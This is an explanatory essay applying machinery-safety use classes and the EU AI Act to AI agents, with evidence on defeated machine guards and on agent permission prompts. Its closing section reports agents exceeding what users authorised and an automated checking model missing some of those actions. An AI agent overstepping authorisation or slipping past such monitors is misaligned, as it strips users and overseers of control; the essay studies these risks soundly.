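# Intended use, foreseeable misuse and abuse of AI agents

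## How machinery safety sorts the uses of a product

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as browsers, files and payment systems, without a person approving every step. The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps, so when an agent causes a loss, it can be hard to tell whether the user misused the product or used it as its maker intended. Manufacturers of machines such as saws and presses face the same question. They sort what people do with a product into intended use, reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse, and the manufacturer's duties depend on the category.

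An AI agent involves three main parties. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer, in EU law, is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity, such as an accountancy firm that runs an agent on its clients' books. The user is whoever gives the agent its task, whether a consumer at home or a worker at a deployer. In a workshop, these parties correspond to the machine's manufacturer, the employer who buys it and its operator.

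### The vocabulary of ISO 12100

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes the method's basic text as ISO 12100. The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2010), applies to all machinery. More specific standards, such as those for woodworking machines or industrial robots, build on it and take precedence where they differ.

ISO defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Intended use (clause 3.23) is use "in accordance with the information for use provided in the instructions". That information can be text, signs, signals or diagrams. Reasonably foreseeable misuse (clause 3.24) is use that the designer did not intend but that "readily predictable human behaviour" can bring about.

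The manufacturer sets a machine's intended use by writing the instructions, but what counts as foreseeable misuse depends on how people behave around machines, whatever the manual says. ISO 12100 defines no further class for conduct worse than foreseeable misuse.

### From the limits of the machine to the warning label

ISO prescribes five steps in a fixed order. The designer sets the limits of the machine, identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each, evaluates whether that risk needs reducing, and reduces it. The first four steps make up risk assessment. The designer repeats the cycle as often as necessary. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the second edition, keeps the five steps and describes each at length. ISO's practical guidance on the 2010 edition, reproduced unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), applies the whole procedure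 to one type of machine.

That machine is a spindle moulder, which is similar to a table saw. A cutter on a vertical spindle sticks up through a table, and the operator pushes wood past it by hand to cut a groove or shape an edge.

Setting the limits means writing down what the assessment covers. Use limits cover the intended use, the foreseeable misuse, the training users are likely to have, and the other people who may come within reach, including visitors and children. Space limits cover the machine's range of movement and the room people need around it. Time limits cover the life of the machine and its parts. For the moulder, the guidance specifies an indoor industrial site with a clear, flat area at least three metres square and a working life of 20,000 hours. It also specifies a belt check every 500 hours and a daily check that the brake stops the spindle in under ten seconds.

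The designer then looks for hazards in every task that brings people near the machine, including cleaning and fault-finding as well as cutting, both when the machine works and when it malfunctions. ISO's draft lists the human behaviour to expect: lapses of concentration, reflexes when something goes wrong, taking the "path of least resistance", and acting under pressure to keep the machine running in all circumstances. ISO bases this step on the assumption that any hazard will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody takes a protective measure against it.

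Estimating a risk means judging how bad the harm could realistically be and how probable it is. The probability depends in turn on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether anyone could avoid or limit the harm once it starts. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance rates the moulder with a simple decision tree:

- severity is slight or serious;
- exposure is occasional or frequent, and becomes frequent above two exposures or fifteen minutes per shift;
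- the probability of the hazardous event is low, medium or high;
- avoidance is possible under some conditions or impossible.

The four ratings give an index from 1 to 6. In straight work, the operator runs a length of timber along a fence past the cutter. One hazard in this work is rated serious, frequent, medium and impossible to avoid, which gives it an index of 5.

The guidance acknowledges that these numerical ratings are subjective and that different teams will not always reach the same result. It says the benefit comes from the discipline of going through every element. ISO's draft also cautions that a designer should not presume a low risk because there have been few accidents or none, which is relevant to any new product.

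At the evaluation step, the designer decides whether the risk is low enough to accept. An index of 5 falls in the highest band. The proposed remedy is a detachable power feed, which moves the wood past the cutter in place of the operator's hands. Since the feed can create new hazards, the designer has to repeat the cycle and consider, for example, an interlock between the feed and the spindle, or an emergency stop.

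ISO also sets the order in which the designer may use remedies. The first is inherently safe design, which removes or reduces the hazard by changing the machine's shape, speed or force, or by mechanising a job that would otherwise bring hands close to the tool. Guards and protective devices come second, for hazards that design cannot practicably remove. On the moulder, they include the guards fitted to the guides for straight and for curved work. Information for use comes last and deals with the risk that remains. The moulder's instructions include checking the quality of the wood and avoiding climb cutting, which means feeding the wood in the direction the cutter turns.

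A warning may not replace a design measure or a guard. ISO states this rule in the draft and justifies it by experience, which shows that features built into a machine tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail, people can bypass them, and people may not follow instructions. The guidance adds that a guard reduces exposure and a slower spindle reduces severity. A warning leaves the hazard in place and mainly improves the operator's chance of avoiding harm, but only if the operator understands it and reacts properly. A manufacturer who prints a warning when it could have fitted a guard has therefore skipped a step, however clear the warning is.

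ISO's rule requires only what is practicable. Designers must rank safety first, then the machine's ability to do its job, then ease of use, then cost. Ease of use also affects safety, since operators have a reason to bypass a guard that slows them down.

### Four classes of use

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and for electrotechnical products, found that industries used these terms in different senses. In August 2021 their technical boards approved a joint working group's fuller scheme, *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021). The scheme covers products in general and is not binding. The working group wrote it for people who draft standards. It offers common understandings of the terms and leaves the definitions to each technical committee.

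Intended use is again use that follows the manufacturer's information, which the working group takes to include labels, instructions, product markings, any user training the manufacturer provides, and promotional or sales material. The EU's AI Act, which uses the term "intended purpose", also counts sales material. If there is no such information, the intended use is whatever people would generally expect.

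The group also has a category for other expected use, which covers things people do with a product that the information does not describe but that nobody could fairly call misuse. The clearest case is medical equipment, where "intended use" refers only to the medical purpose and maintenance falls under a separate term, "normal use".

Reasonably foreseeable misuse departs from the manufacturer's information but results from lawful and readily predictable behaviour by someone acting in good faith. Conduct falls into the last class, other misuse or abuse, if the manufacturer could not reasonably have anticipated it or if the user is fully aware that it is unlawful. The working group describes the whole class as use in bad faith, although the first condition would also cover unforeseeable use in good faith.

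The table applies the scheme to the spindle moulder. The examples of intended use and foreseeable misuse follow the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance; the others are illustrations.

| Class | On the spindle moulder | What the manufacturer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | An experienced joiner cuts a groove in a square length of timber with a standard cutter | Assess the risk and reduce it, by design before guards and by guards before warnings |
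| Other expected use | The joiner marks out a workpiece on the table while the spindle stands still | Cover it too, since product requirements should extend at least to all normally expected use |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | An untrained operator uses the machine; someone feeds in round stock, metal, or wood with nails in it | Under ISO 12100, the same assessment and the same order of measures; for other products, the standards committee decides in the light of EU law |
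| Other misuse (abuse) | Someone starts the spindle to injure a colleague who is changing the cutter; someone winds a rope round the spindle to haul in a trailer | Nothing, except in fields such as security |

If people will predictably use a machine in a way the manual forbids, the manufacturer must still assess that use as a foreseeable misuse. The moulder's specification, for example, rules out tenoning (cutting the projecting tongue of a joint) and restricts the machine to experienced professionals, but the guidance lists both tenoning and use by untrained operators as foreseeable misuses.

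Intended use can also be dangerous. Most reported accidents on this kind of machine happen when the wood kicks back or the cutter snatches it and the operator touches the tool. They happen mainly during straight work, the first job on the list of intended uses. Missing or unsuitable guards are among the common causes. Even so, the manufacturer's heaviest duties concern people who are using the machine as intended.

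Under the 2021 scheme, foreseeable misuse can be deliberate, so intent alone does not turn misuse into abuse. A joiner may know that the manual forbids round stock but feed it in anyway to finish a job before the end of the day. The joiner acts deliberately but in good faith, so the manufacturer remains responsible for the misuse.

Conduct that is both unlawful and predictable fits the classes less well. Under ISO's 2010 definition, the only test for misuse is whether it can result from readily predictable behaviour. The CEN and CENELEC group adds a test of lawfulness. A knowingly unlawful use then counts as abuse, which the manufacturer may disregard, even if every manufacturer can predict it. ISO's draft of October 2025 similarly excludes misuse from the risk assessment if it is illegal or does not result from readily predictable behaviour. This matters little for a spindle moulder, which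 few people would use to commit a crime. It matters much more for a product that can write letters and move money, because some of the most predictable misuse is also criminal.

The working group names one exception, which is security. Locks and firewalls exist because some people act in bad faith, so their designers have to consider those people. ISO makes a matching exception in the draft. Designers must consider cyber threats that could affect safety, and should treat a breach as something that can set off a hazardous event, not as a new hazard. How much abuse the provider of an AI agent has to plan for therefore depends heavily on whether an agent with access to accounts and files falls under this exception.

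### What ISO 12100 leaves out, and its revision

The scope of ISO 12100 excludes damage to property, domestic animals and the environment, and does not mention data. The standard defines harm as injury or damage to health, so the loss of data cannot count as harm. By this definition, an agent causes no harm when it pays the wrong supplier, deletes a folder of photographs or sends a confidential file to a stranger. Two other definitions make the standard even less applicable to agents. A machine must have at least one moving part, and the 2010 concept of "failure" does not apply to items that consist only of software.

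The procedure can carry over to agents once somebody supplies a wider idea of harm. In a note to the scope of its draft, ISO calls it "equally effective" for other risks, such as damage to property, but cites no cases. The severity scale in the moulder example measures harm by fractures, stitches and days off work, so a designer of agents would need an equivalent for lost money or leaked correspondence. The 2021 scheme transfers more easily because its classes depend on what the user does and knows, not on the kind of damage that follows.

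The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 has not yet been replaced, although the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. ISO circulated drafts of a new edition in December 2024, October 2025 and July 2026. The first failed the vote among CEN's members, and the second failed at both ISO and CEN. Voting on the third closed on 15 September 2026, and a week later Certifico (2026), an Italian technical publisher, still listed the new edition as under development.

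Part of the delay comes from a dispute over when a designer may stop reducing risk. The drafts introduce the term "tolerable risk" for a level of risk that society accepts in a given context and that at least meets the legal requirements. CEN-CENELEC's newsletter article *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* describes the term as one of the most contentious issues, because the Machinery Regulation uses "residual risk", the risk left after protective measures. In the slides *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), France objects that the draft's flow chart lets a manufacturer declare a risk tolerable and leave the procedure without going through the measures in order, and so accept risks that could have been reduced. The definition's reference to legal requirements ought to prevent this in Europe, but a designer working from the chart alone would not see that reference.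 *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software, reports that the third draft keeps the chart unchanged.

The revision barely changes how uses are sorted. The third draft, as reproduced in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), keeps the 2010 definition of foreseeable misuse and cuts only the closing words "provided in the instructions" from the definition of intended use. It also drops the note that excluded software-only items from the concept of failure.

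The second draft's additions on artificial intelligence are brief. Designers are to record any limitations on the use of AI, such as the type of data used to train it, among the machine's use limits. The draft also adds "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence" to the reasons why a machine may not perform its intended function, alongside component failures and software errors. ISO lists these reasons separately from operator mistakes and foreseeable misuse, so a machine that learns dangerous behaviour counts as a malfunction rather than a case of misuse.

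## Intended use and the weight of advertising

Misuse is a departure from a product's intended use, so identifying it requires knowing what the product is for. This is easy for a spindle moulder, because the manual lists its jobs and the machine's shape rules out most others. An AI agent typically comes with a text box and a claim that it can do almost any work people do on a computer. The text box rules out very little, and the provider may never have considered the task a particular user types in.

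### Instructions, advertising or the user's choice

Under ISO 12100, the instructions define a machine's intended use. This gives certainty, because there is only one document to consult and no need to interpret advertising slogans. It also lets a manufacturer advertise a machine for more uses than the manual covers. This does little harm in machinery, because the designer must assess foreseeable misuse anyway.

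Article 3(12) of the EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". This includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider specifies in the instructions, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Advertisements therefore help define the intended purpose along with the manual, as they do in the CEN and CENELEC scheme of 2021.

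A third view is that the user determines an agent's intended use. The same agent can book a flight in the morning and reject a job applicant in the afternoon. On this view, it has no particular purpose until somebody sets it a goal, and its developer is no more responsible for every use than a computer manufacturer is for every spreadsheet made on its computers.

### What depends on the answer in the AI Act

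The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify as one in two ways under Article 6. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, already regulated by EU safety law, if that product needs a third-party assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III to the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. An office agent is much more likely to fall under Annex III than under product law.

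Annex III describes most of its entries by what a system is "intended" for. A system becomes high-risk when sorting CVs is part of its intended purpose, not merely because it can sort them, so its classification depends heavily on how the provider advertises it.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process that resembles the one in ISO 12100. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It then estimates and evaluates the risks in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and adds what it learns after the product is on sale. As in ISO 12100, the provider first removes or reduces risks through design as far as technically feasible, then controls those it cannot remove, and finally gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

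The provider of an AI agent has a stronger reason than a machine manufacturer to define its product narrowly on paper. ISO 12100 applies to every machine, so a narrow intended use only moves a dangerous job from one part of the assessment to another. But Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems. If a provider successfully keeps recruitment, credit and the other listed uses out of the intended purpose, the agent is not classed as high-risk, and the provider has no duty under Article 9 to assess anything, including the misuse it can foresee.

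### The Commission's draft guidelines

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Paragraphs 10 to 14 cover intended purpose.

Paragraph 10 repeats the definition of intended purpose in Article 3(12) and distinguishes it from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is by definition a use outside that purpose. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe the functions and envisaged use of their systems clearly enough to leave no ambiguity about scope. If a system is meant for several contexts, the provider should describe them all.

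Paragraph 12 is the important one for agents because it concerns systems with several purposes and systems built on general-purpose models. The European Commission considers everything the provider publishes or agrees to, adding contracts, terms of service and usage policies to the materials named in Article 3(12). If these describe the system as "broadly applicable" across settings and tasks, without setting consistent limits or ruling out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

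Under the same paragraph, a disclaimer in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning in effect promote those uses. Any limits must be clear, concrete and coherent "across all materials".

Under paragraph 13, providers classify their own systems and the market surveillance authorities supervise the classification. Paragraph 14 warns distributors, importers, deployers and others that they can take on a provider's obligations under Article 25, for example by changing what a system is for.

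The guidelines are not binding, and under paragraph 6 only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also missed their original deadline of February 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. There seems to be no final version yet. On 30 July, *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, still described the text as a draft. No later version has been found, so the May 2026 wording is the only one available for these paragraphs.

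### The argument in four premises

The Commission's position on broadly advertised systems rests on four premises:

1. What the provider publishes about a system, including its advertising, determines the intended purpose.
2. A provider that presents a system as fit for a general range of tasks, without consistent limits, intends it for the high-risk tasks within that range.
3. An exclusion in one document does not remove a high-risk use that the rest of the provider's material promotes.
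4. A system whose provider intends it for a high-risk use is a high-risk system.

If all four hold, an agent that its provider advertises for almost any office task is high-risk until the provider limits it properly.

The weight given to advertising is hard to dispute, because Article 3(12) explicitly mentions promotional and sales materials. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left this definition unchanged. Its Recital 7, which concerns safety components, describes the intended purpose as "determined by the provider".

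The weakest step in the argument is the one from a general claim to a specific use. Article 3(12) refers to a specific context that the provider has specified, and a provider who uses a slogan like "give it any job" has not specified one. The provider could argue that such a slogan leaves the purpose undefined rather than unlimited. The Commission's reference to foreseeable uses adds to the difficulty, because foreseeability also defines foreseeable misuse, which falls outside the intended purpose under paragraph 10.

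The Digital Omnibus gives this objection some support. It bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies to a provider if generating such images is the system's intended purpose. It also applies if generating them is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. If the legislators had thought that a foreseeable use was already an intended one, they would hardly have needed the second case.

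The Commission can reasonably reply that foreseeability only reinforces a conclusion it draws from the provider's own presentation. The alternative would also reward vagueness, because a company that advertises an agent for sorting CVs would have to meet the high-risk requirements, while a competitor could avoid them by selling an equally capable agent to the same recruiters for "all your office work". The Act's aim strongly supports this argument, but its wording supports it less, and a court could accept the aim and still read "specified" more strictly than the Commission does. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* counts this point among principles that in some cases significantly broaden the high-risk rules.

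The definition lists the provider's materials but does not rank disclaimers above or below the rest. A customer who buys an agent after watching it shortlist candidates in a demonstration has been shown quite specifically what it is for. This weakens an argument the provider's lawyer might make, that an express exclusion should prevail over a loose slogan because the specific usually prevails over the general. The Commission's rule is also moderate, because it disregards an exclusion only when the provider's other material contradicts it. A provider that repeats the exclusion everywhere and stops showing recruitment in its demonstrations can rely on it.

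The last premise has exceptions. Article 6(3) lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment. The exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, and ranking applicants by their CVs is profiling. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) expects the exception to be narrower than many providers anticipate. As the law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect classification because it does not change the purpose or area of use. Providers often sell agents with a human approval step before the final action, and on this reading they cannot rely on that step to avoid high-risk classification.

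### How American law treats a device maker's claims

US medical device law has long dealt with sellers whose advertisements contradict their labels. A product is a medical device only if it is intended for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so intent again determines whether the heavier rules apply. The regulation on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4, defines it as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intent from labelling, advertising, and oral or written statements by the firm or its representatives, as well as from the product's design and the circumstances in which the firm distributes it.

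The Commission's view of disclaimers is not unusual. A wristband that measures the pulse is a fitness product if the seller advertises it for pacing a run, but a medical device if the seller advertises it for detecting a dangerous heart rhythm. In the second case, a line in the leaflet that reads "not for medical use" is unlikely to change that classification.

The two systems use claims differently, though. In the US, an advertisement is evidence of what the maker intends, and the FDA can weigh it against other evidence. Under Article 3(12), the provider's published information determines the purpose, regardless of what the provider actually intended. The American test can therefore cover a firm that designs and distributes a product for a use it keeps out of its advertising, while the European definition, taken literally, cannot.

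American law also gives little support to the idea that the user sets a product's purpose. Doctors may use an approved device for something its label does not mention. Since a 2021 amendment, the FDA does not treat such a use as the manufacturer's intended use only because the manufacturer knows about it. The doctor's choice does not change the device's intended use or make the doctor a manufacturer.

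The comparison is awkward for the Commission on general claims. Under FDA guidance from 1998, clearance for a general function, such as cutting tissue, does not automatically cover promotion for a particular disease, which may be a new intended use that needs its own review. The FDA therefore does not always treat a general claim as including the specific use, whereas the Commission does. Each regulator nevertheless chooses the reading that brings the riskier specific use under scrutiny.

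### The user as provider under Article 25

The best legal basis for the opposing view is Article 25(1)(c) of the Act. As reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, it treats a deployer or other third party as the provider of a high-risk system if they change the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk" and so make it high-risk. The provision expressly includes general-purpose systems. A provider that sold a general tool can therefore argue that the legislators foresaw this situation, and that a customer who chose to screen applicants with the tool should take on the duties that come with that choice.

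The argument works for some cases but cannot replace the Commission's reading. If the provider's advertising already covers recruitment, a customer who uses the agent for recruitment has not changed its intended purpose, so Article 25(1)(c) does not apply. Any analysis therefore has to start with what the provider published. A provider that classified its own product wrongly should not benefit from the phrase "has not been classified", since its mistake would then pass the duties on to its customers.

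The opposing view would also leave almost no room for high-risk misuse. If choosing a high-risk task were always enough to change the intended purpose, each instance would create a new intended purpose and a new provider. An employee who once pasted a few CVs into a travel-booking agent would turn the employer into a provider. It makes more sense to require a lasting change of use, as when a firm adopts the agent as its recruitment tool and writes its own instructions for the staff who use it. The Act does not draw this line, but the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may do so.

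A firm that does become a provider takes on the duties in Article 16, including a conformity assessment of a system that somebody else built. Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, addresses that problem. The initial provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with the new one. The AI Act Service Desk marks as amended a list of what this includes:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16;
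- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

These duties do not apply if the initial provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exemption is valuable to providers, but its scope is unclear. Read literally, it cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the initial provider from its role. A provider that forbids high-risk uses would then remain a provider, alongside the customer who ignored the ban, while one that said nothing would be released. This would penalise caution. The rest of the sentence containing the exemption mentions only the duties to cooperate and to hand over documentation, so the legislators probably meant to remove only those.

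The other question is how clear "clearly specified" has to be. The draft guidelines do not apply paragraph 12's consistency test to Article 25(2). Without that test, a provider could advertise an agent for everything, exclude high-risk uses in one clause of its terms, and then refuse to help a customer who had believed the advertising. The same test ought to apply to Article 25(2), so that a clause too weak to exclude a use from the intended purpose does not end the provider's duty to cooperate.

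### Two advertisements for one agent

Suppose a company sells an agent that can read files, browse the web and send email. The agent's instructions and terms both exclude recruitment. A firm with ten employees gives the agent 200 job applications and asks it to shortlist five, and it does.

The software is identical in both versions of the story. In the first, the company advertises the agent with the words: "Hand over any job. It clears your inbox, chases your invoices and finds your next hire." In the second, the advertisement reads: "Travel and expenses for small offices. Not for assessing people, so please keep job applications away from it." The website, demonstrations and technical documentation in the second version all keep to the same limit.

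| Who fixes the intended use | Broad advertisement | Narrow advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions | The firm misused the agent | The firm misused the agent |
| Everything the provider publishes | The firm used the agent as intended; the agent is high-risk and its provider owes an Article 9 assessment | The firm misused the agent; the agent is not high-risk on this ground |
| The user's choice of task | The firm set a high-risk purpose and may be the new provider | The firm set a high-risk purpose and may be the new provider |

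Only the middle row distinguishes between the two companies. The distinction seems right, because one company invited the firm to do what it did and the other told it not to.

The broad advertisement is an easy case because it mentions hiring. If the company dropped that part, the second sentence would read "It clears your inbox and chases your invoices." The advertisement would then promise to do any job and name two harmless ones. Under paragraph 12 the result would probably be the same, because the presentation is general and the company has not limited it consistently. But the company could now say that it excluded recruitment in two documents and that nothing in its advertising promotes it. Two market surveillance authorities could easily disagree about whether "any job" promotes recruitment. Real advertising for agents is often closer to this version, and providers' published exclusions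 should be tested in the same way.

The narrow advertisement has a different weakness, which is that it can free the company from assessing misuse it can foresee. Plenty of small firms will give job applications to an agent that can read them, despite the warning. The manufacturer of a spindle moulder would have to assess such foreseeable misuse and try to design it out. The company has no such duty under Article 9, because a consistent warning has kept its agent out of the high-risk class. It need not even make the agent decline job applications. If a small firm then adopts the agent for recruitment, that firm may become the provider, and the company can refuse to cooperate because it clearly specified that this should not happen. The only party with a duty to assess the risk to applicants would then be a ten-person firm with no access to the system's internals.

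The Commission's rule can still be right despite this. It requires providers to mean what they say, and a firm that ignores a plain exclusion has little reason to complain. But the applicants agreed to none of this. EU law could protect them in the way its ban on intimate images does, by requiring providers to take reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse even if they never intended it. It is also unclear whether a purpose as broad as "any job" can support a risk assessment at all, and who pays the applicant or the firm when something goes wrong.

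### The delay of the high-risk rules

None of these duties applies yet. Under the Digital Omnibus, Articles 6, 9 and 25 will apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) to systems that are high-risk because of Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) to AI in products under existing EU safety law. The legislators said they postponed the dates because technical standards and guidance were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities.

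CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. One harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out that month, and the rest were still in development.

The Digital Omnibus moves the Machinery Regulation to the part of the AI Act's Annex I whose products are largely exempt from the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add requirements equivalent to the Act's, including those of its Article 9, to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer that builds AI into a spindle moulder, for example, will have to meet them under the Machinery Regulation.

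Agents that reach the market before the new rules apply may be exempt from them for some time. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Providers update agents often, so many will lose the exemption quickly, although it is not yet settled which updates are significant. A new advertisement does not change the design, and it is unclear whether the new rules would apply to an older agent that was not high-risk at the cut-off but that its provider later advertised, unaltered, for hiring.

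## Foreseeable misuse by people acting in good faith

A small firm that gives job applications to an agent sold only for travel and expenses is misusing it, under both the Commission's interpretation and ISO's. Whether the provider should have expected this is a separate question. ISO 12100 limits foreseeable misuse to what can result from "readily predictable human behaviour" but does not define "readily predictable". Designers must rely on its examples of such behaviour and on the evidence the standard requires them to collect about how people use similar machines.

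### The behaviour designers must expect

The 2010 edition of ISO's standard lists lapses of concentration, reflexes, shortcuts, pressure to keep production going, loss of control by the operator (especially of a hand-held or mobile machine), and the behaviour of particular groups, such as children. The 2025 draft adds psychological stress and inexperienced operators who accidentally disable a safety function.

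Most good-faith misuse has an ordinary cause that would affect almost anyone in the same position. A designer cannot know which joiner will grab at a slipping workpiece, but over a machine's working life of 20,000 hours somebody probably will. Behaviour is readily predictable in this sense when the situation tends to produce it, whoever the user is.

ISO separately addresses safeguards that people switch off or work around. Designers must consider both whether someone could defeat a protective measure and whether they would want to. People have a reason to do so when the measure slows production, is hard to use, interferes with something else they want to do, or seems unsuitable. The draft adds another reason, which is that the measure prevents a task altogether.

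ISO also tells designers to allow for the "relatively low reliability" of measures that depend on attention, correct behaviour or training, compared with proven technical ones. This matters for agents because a common safeguard is a person who reads and approves each proposed action.

### Disabled guards in German workshops

The main evidence on how often people defeat machine guards comes from Germany's statutory accident insurers, whose umbrella body is now DGUV. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues reported two surveys they carried out for the insurers in 2004, mainly in metalworking.

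For the first survey in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), 940 people completed a short questionnaire. About 65% were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were employees and managers attending training courses. On average, they estimated that people had defeated nearly 37% of the safeguards on machines, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. Safety specialists employed by the firms estimated just under a third. Nobody counted the safeguards, and people whose job is to find dangerous machines may remember those machines best.

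The second survey examined 202 actual cases. Inspectors completed a longer questionnaire, with the operator where possible, whenever they found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit or an employee pointed one out. Since every case involved a defeated safeguard, the sample cannot show how common the practice is, but it is good evidence of how and why people do it.

Defeating the guard took about twelve minutes on average, and in roughly three quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a tool for it. The benefits operators most often reported were faster work or a better view of the process. For about 30 to 40% of the machines on which people had defeated a guard for automatic running or setting up, there was no safe way to do the job with the guard in place. In 69% of cases where people had defeated a guard for a particular task, they did not restore it for automatic running.

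Inspectors rated the resulting danger at 4.23 on average and operators at 2.53, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Apfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, because someone who has worked at a machine with a defeated guard a thousand times without injury comes to believe that nothing ever happens. Yet 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents had occurred on the 202 machines, although defeated guards did not cause all of them.

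Employers tolerated people defeating the guards in almost 60% of the cases. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown people how to do it, and in 10 the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a code or a key.

The insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with 839 respondents, recruited through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 37%, because the first survey asked about safeguards in metalworking and the second about machines in all industries. For wood and metal firms alone, the newer estimate was 39.6%. Most respondents nevertheless believed that defeating safeguards had become less common over the previous ten years.

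In the later survey, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected where managers tolerated defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. About one respondent in five had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat a safeguard. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a summary of the survey, attributes roughly 10,000 injuries a year to defeated safeguards.

### Measuring the incentive in advance

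A survey can only record what people have already done, but ISO 14119, the standard for interlocking devices, requires designers to look beforehand for motives to defeat the device. An interlocking device is typically a switch that stops a machine when someone opens its guard. The current edition dates from 2024. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a manufacturer's guide to the previous edition, describes a four-step process for minimising the motivation to defeat such a device, starting with basic measures in its design and installation.

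The accident insurers' research institute developed a method, now part of the standard, for assessing the incentive to defeat a machine's safeguards. DGUV's *MaSeM* describes a web application that implements the method. The assessor, who must know the machine, lists its modes of operation and its safeguards. For each safeguard, the assessor then lists every task people do in the area it protects and what they would gain in each by defeating it, such as higher output or a better view. The application calculates the incentive from these answers. A manufacturer can do this assessment while still designing the machine.

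The method assumes that workers have reasons for what they do. Manufacturing Automation, a trade magazine, argues that a rational worker would not defeat a guard, and a rational employer would not allow it, unless somebody gained from it. The remedy is to remove the gain. ISO (2007), in an amendment to an earlier edition, notes that alternative modes of operation can avoid the temptation to defeat a guard. If operators open a guard because they need to watch the cut, a mode that lets them watch it safely will probably achieve more than another warning sign.

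The same method works for an agent's permission prompts, which require the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to reorganise a large program, which takes several hundred small actions. The programmer has to stay at the desk to approve them unless the prompts are turned off. This creates a strong incentive to turn them off, which an assessor could have recorded before anyone had used the product.

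### Five predictable ways to misuse an agent

Much of the published evidence on these habits comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and concerns Claude Code, its programming agent. Programmers are not typical users. Anthropic also published many of the figures to support replacing most permission prompts with "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. The figures are still unusually detailed, and some are unflattering to the product.

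**Approving without reading.** Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the actions are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users skip reading the prompts. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval, so they do object when a question seems worth considering.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a single prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although they knew that someone was evaluating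 them. Having nothing to lose less easily explains the decline within sessions, from about 17% of dangerous commands caught early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A provider whose main safeguard is approval therefore relies on something that mostly fails, and ISO's rule on reliability would require its risk assessment to reflect that. ISO prefers remedies like auto mode, which replaces a person's attention with a technical measure. However, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account from Anthropic, reports that the checking model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorised.

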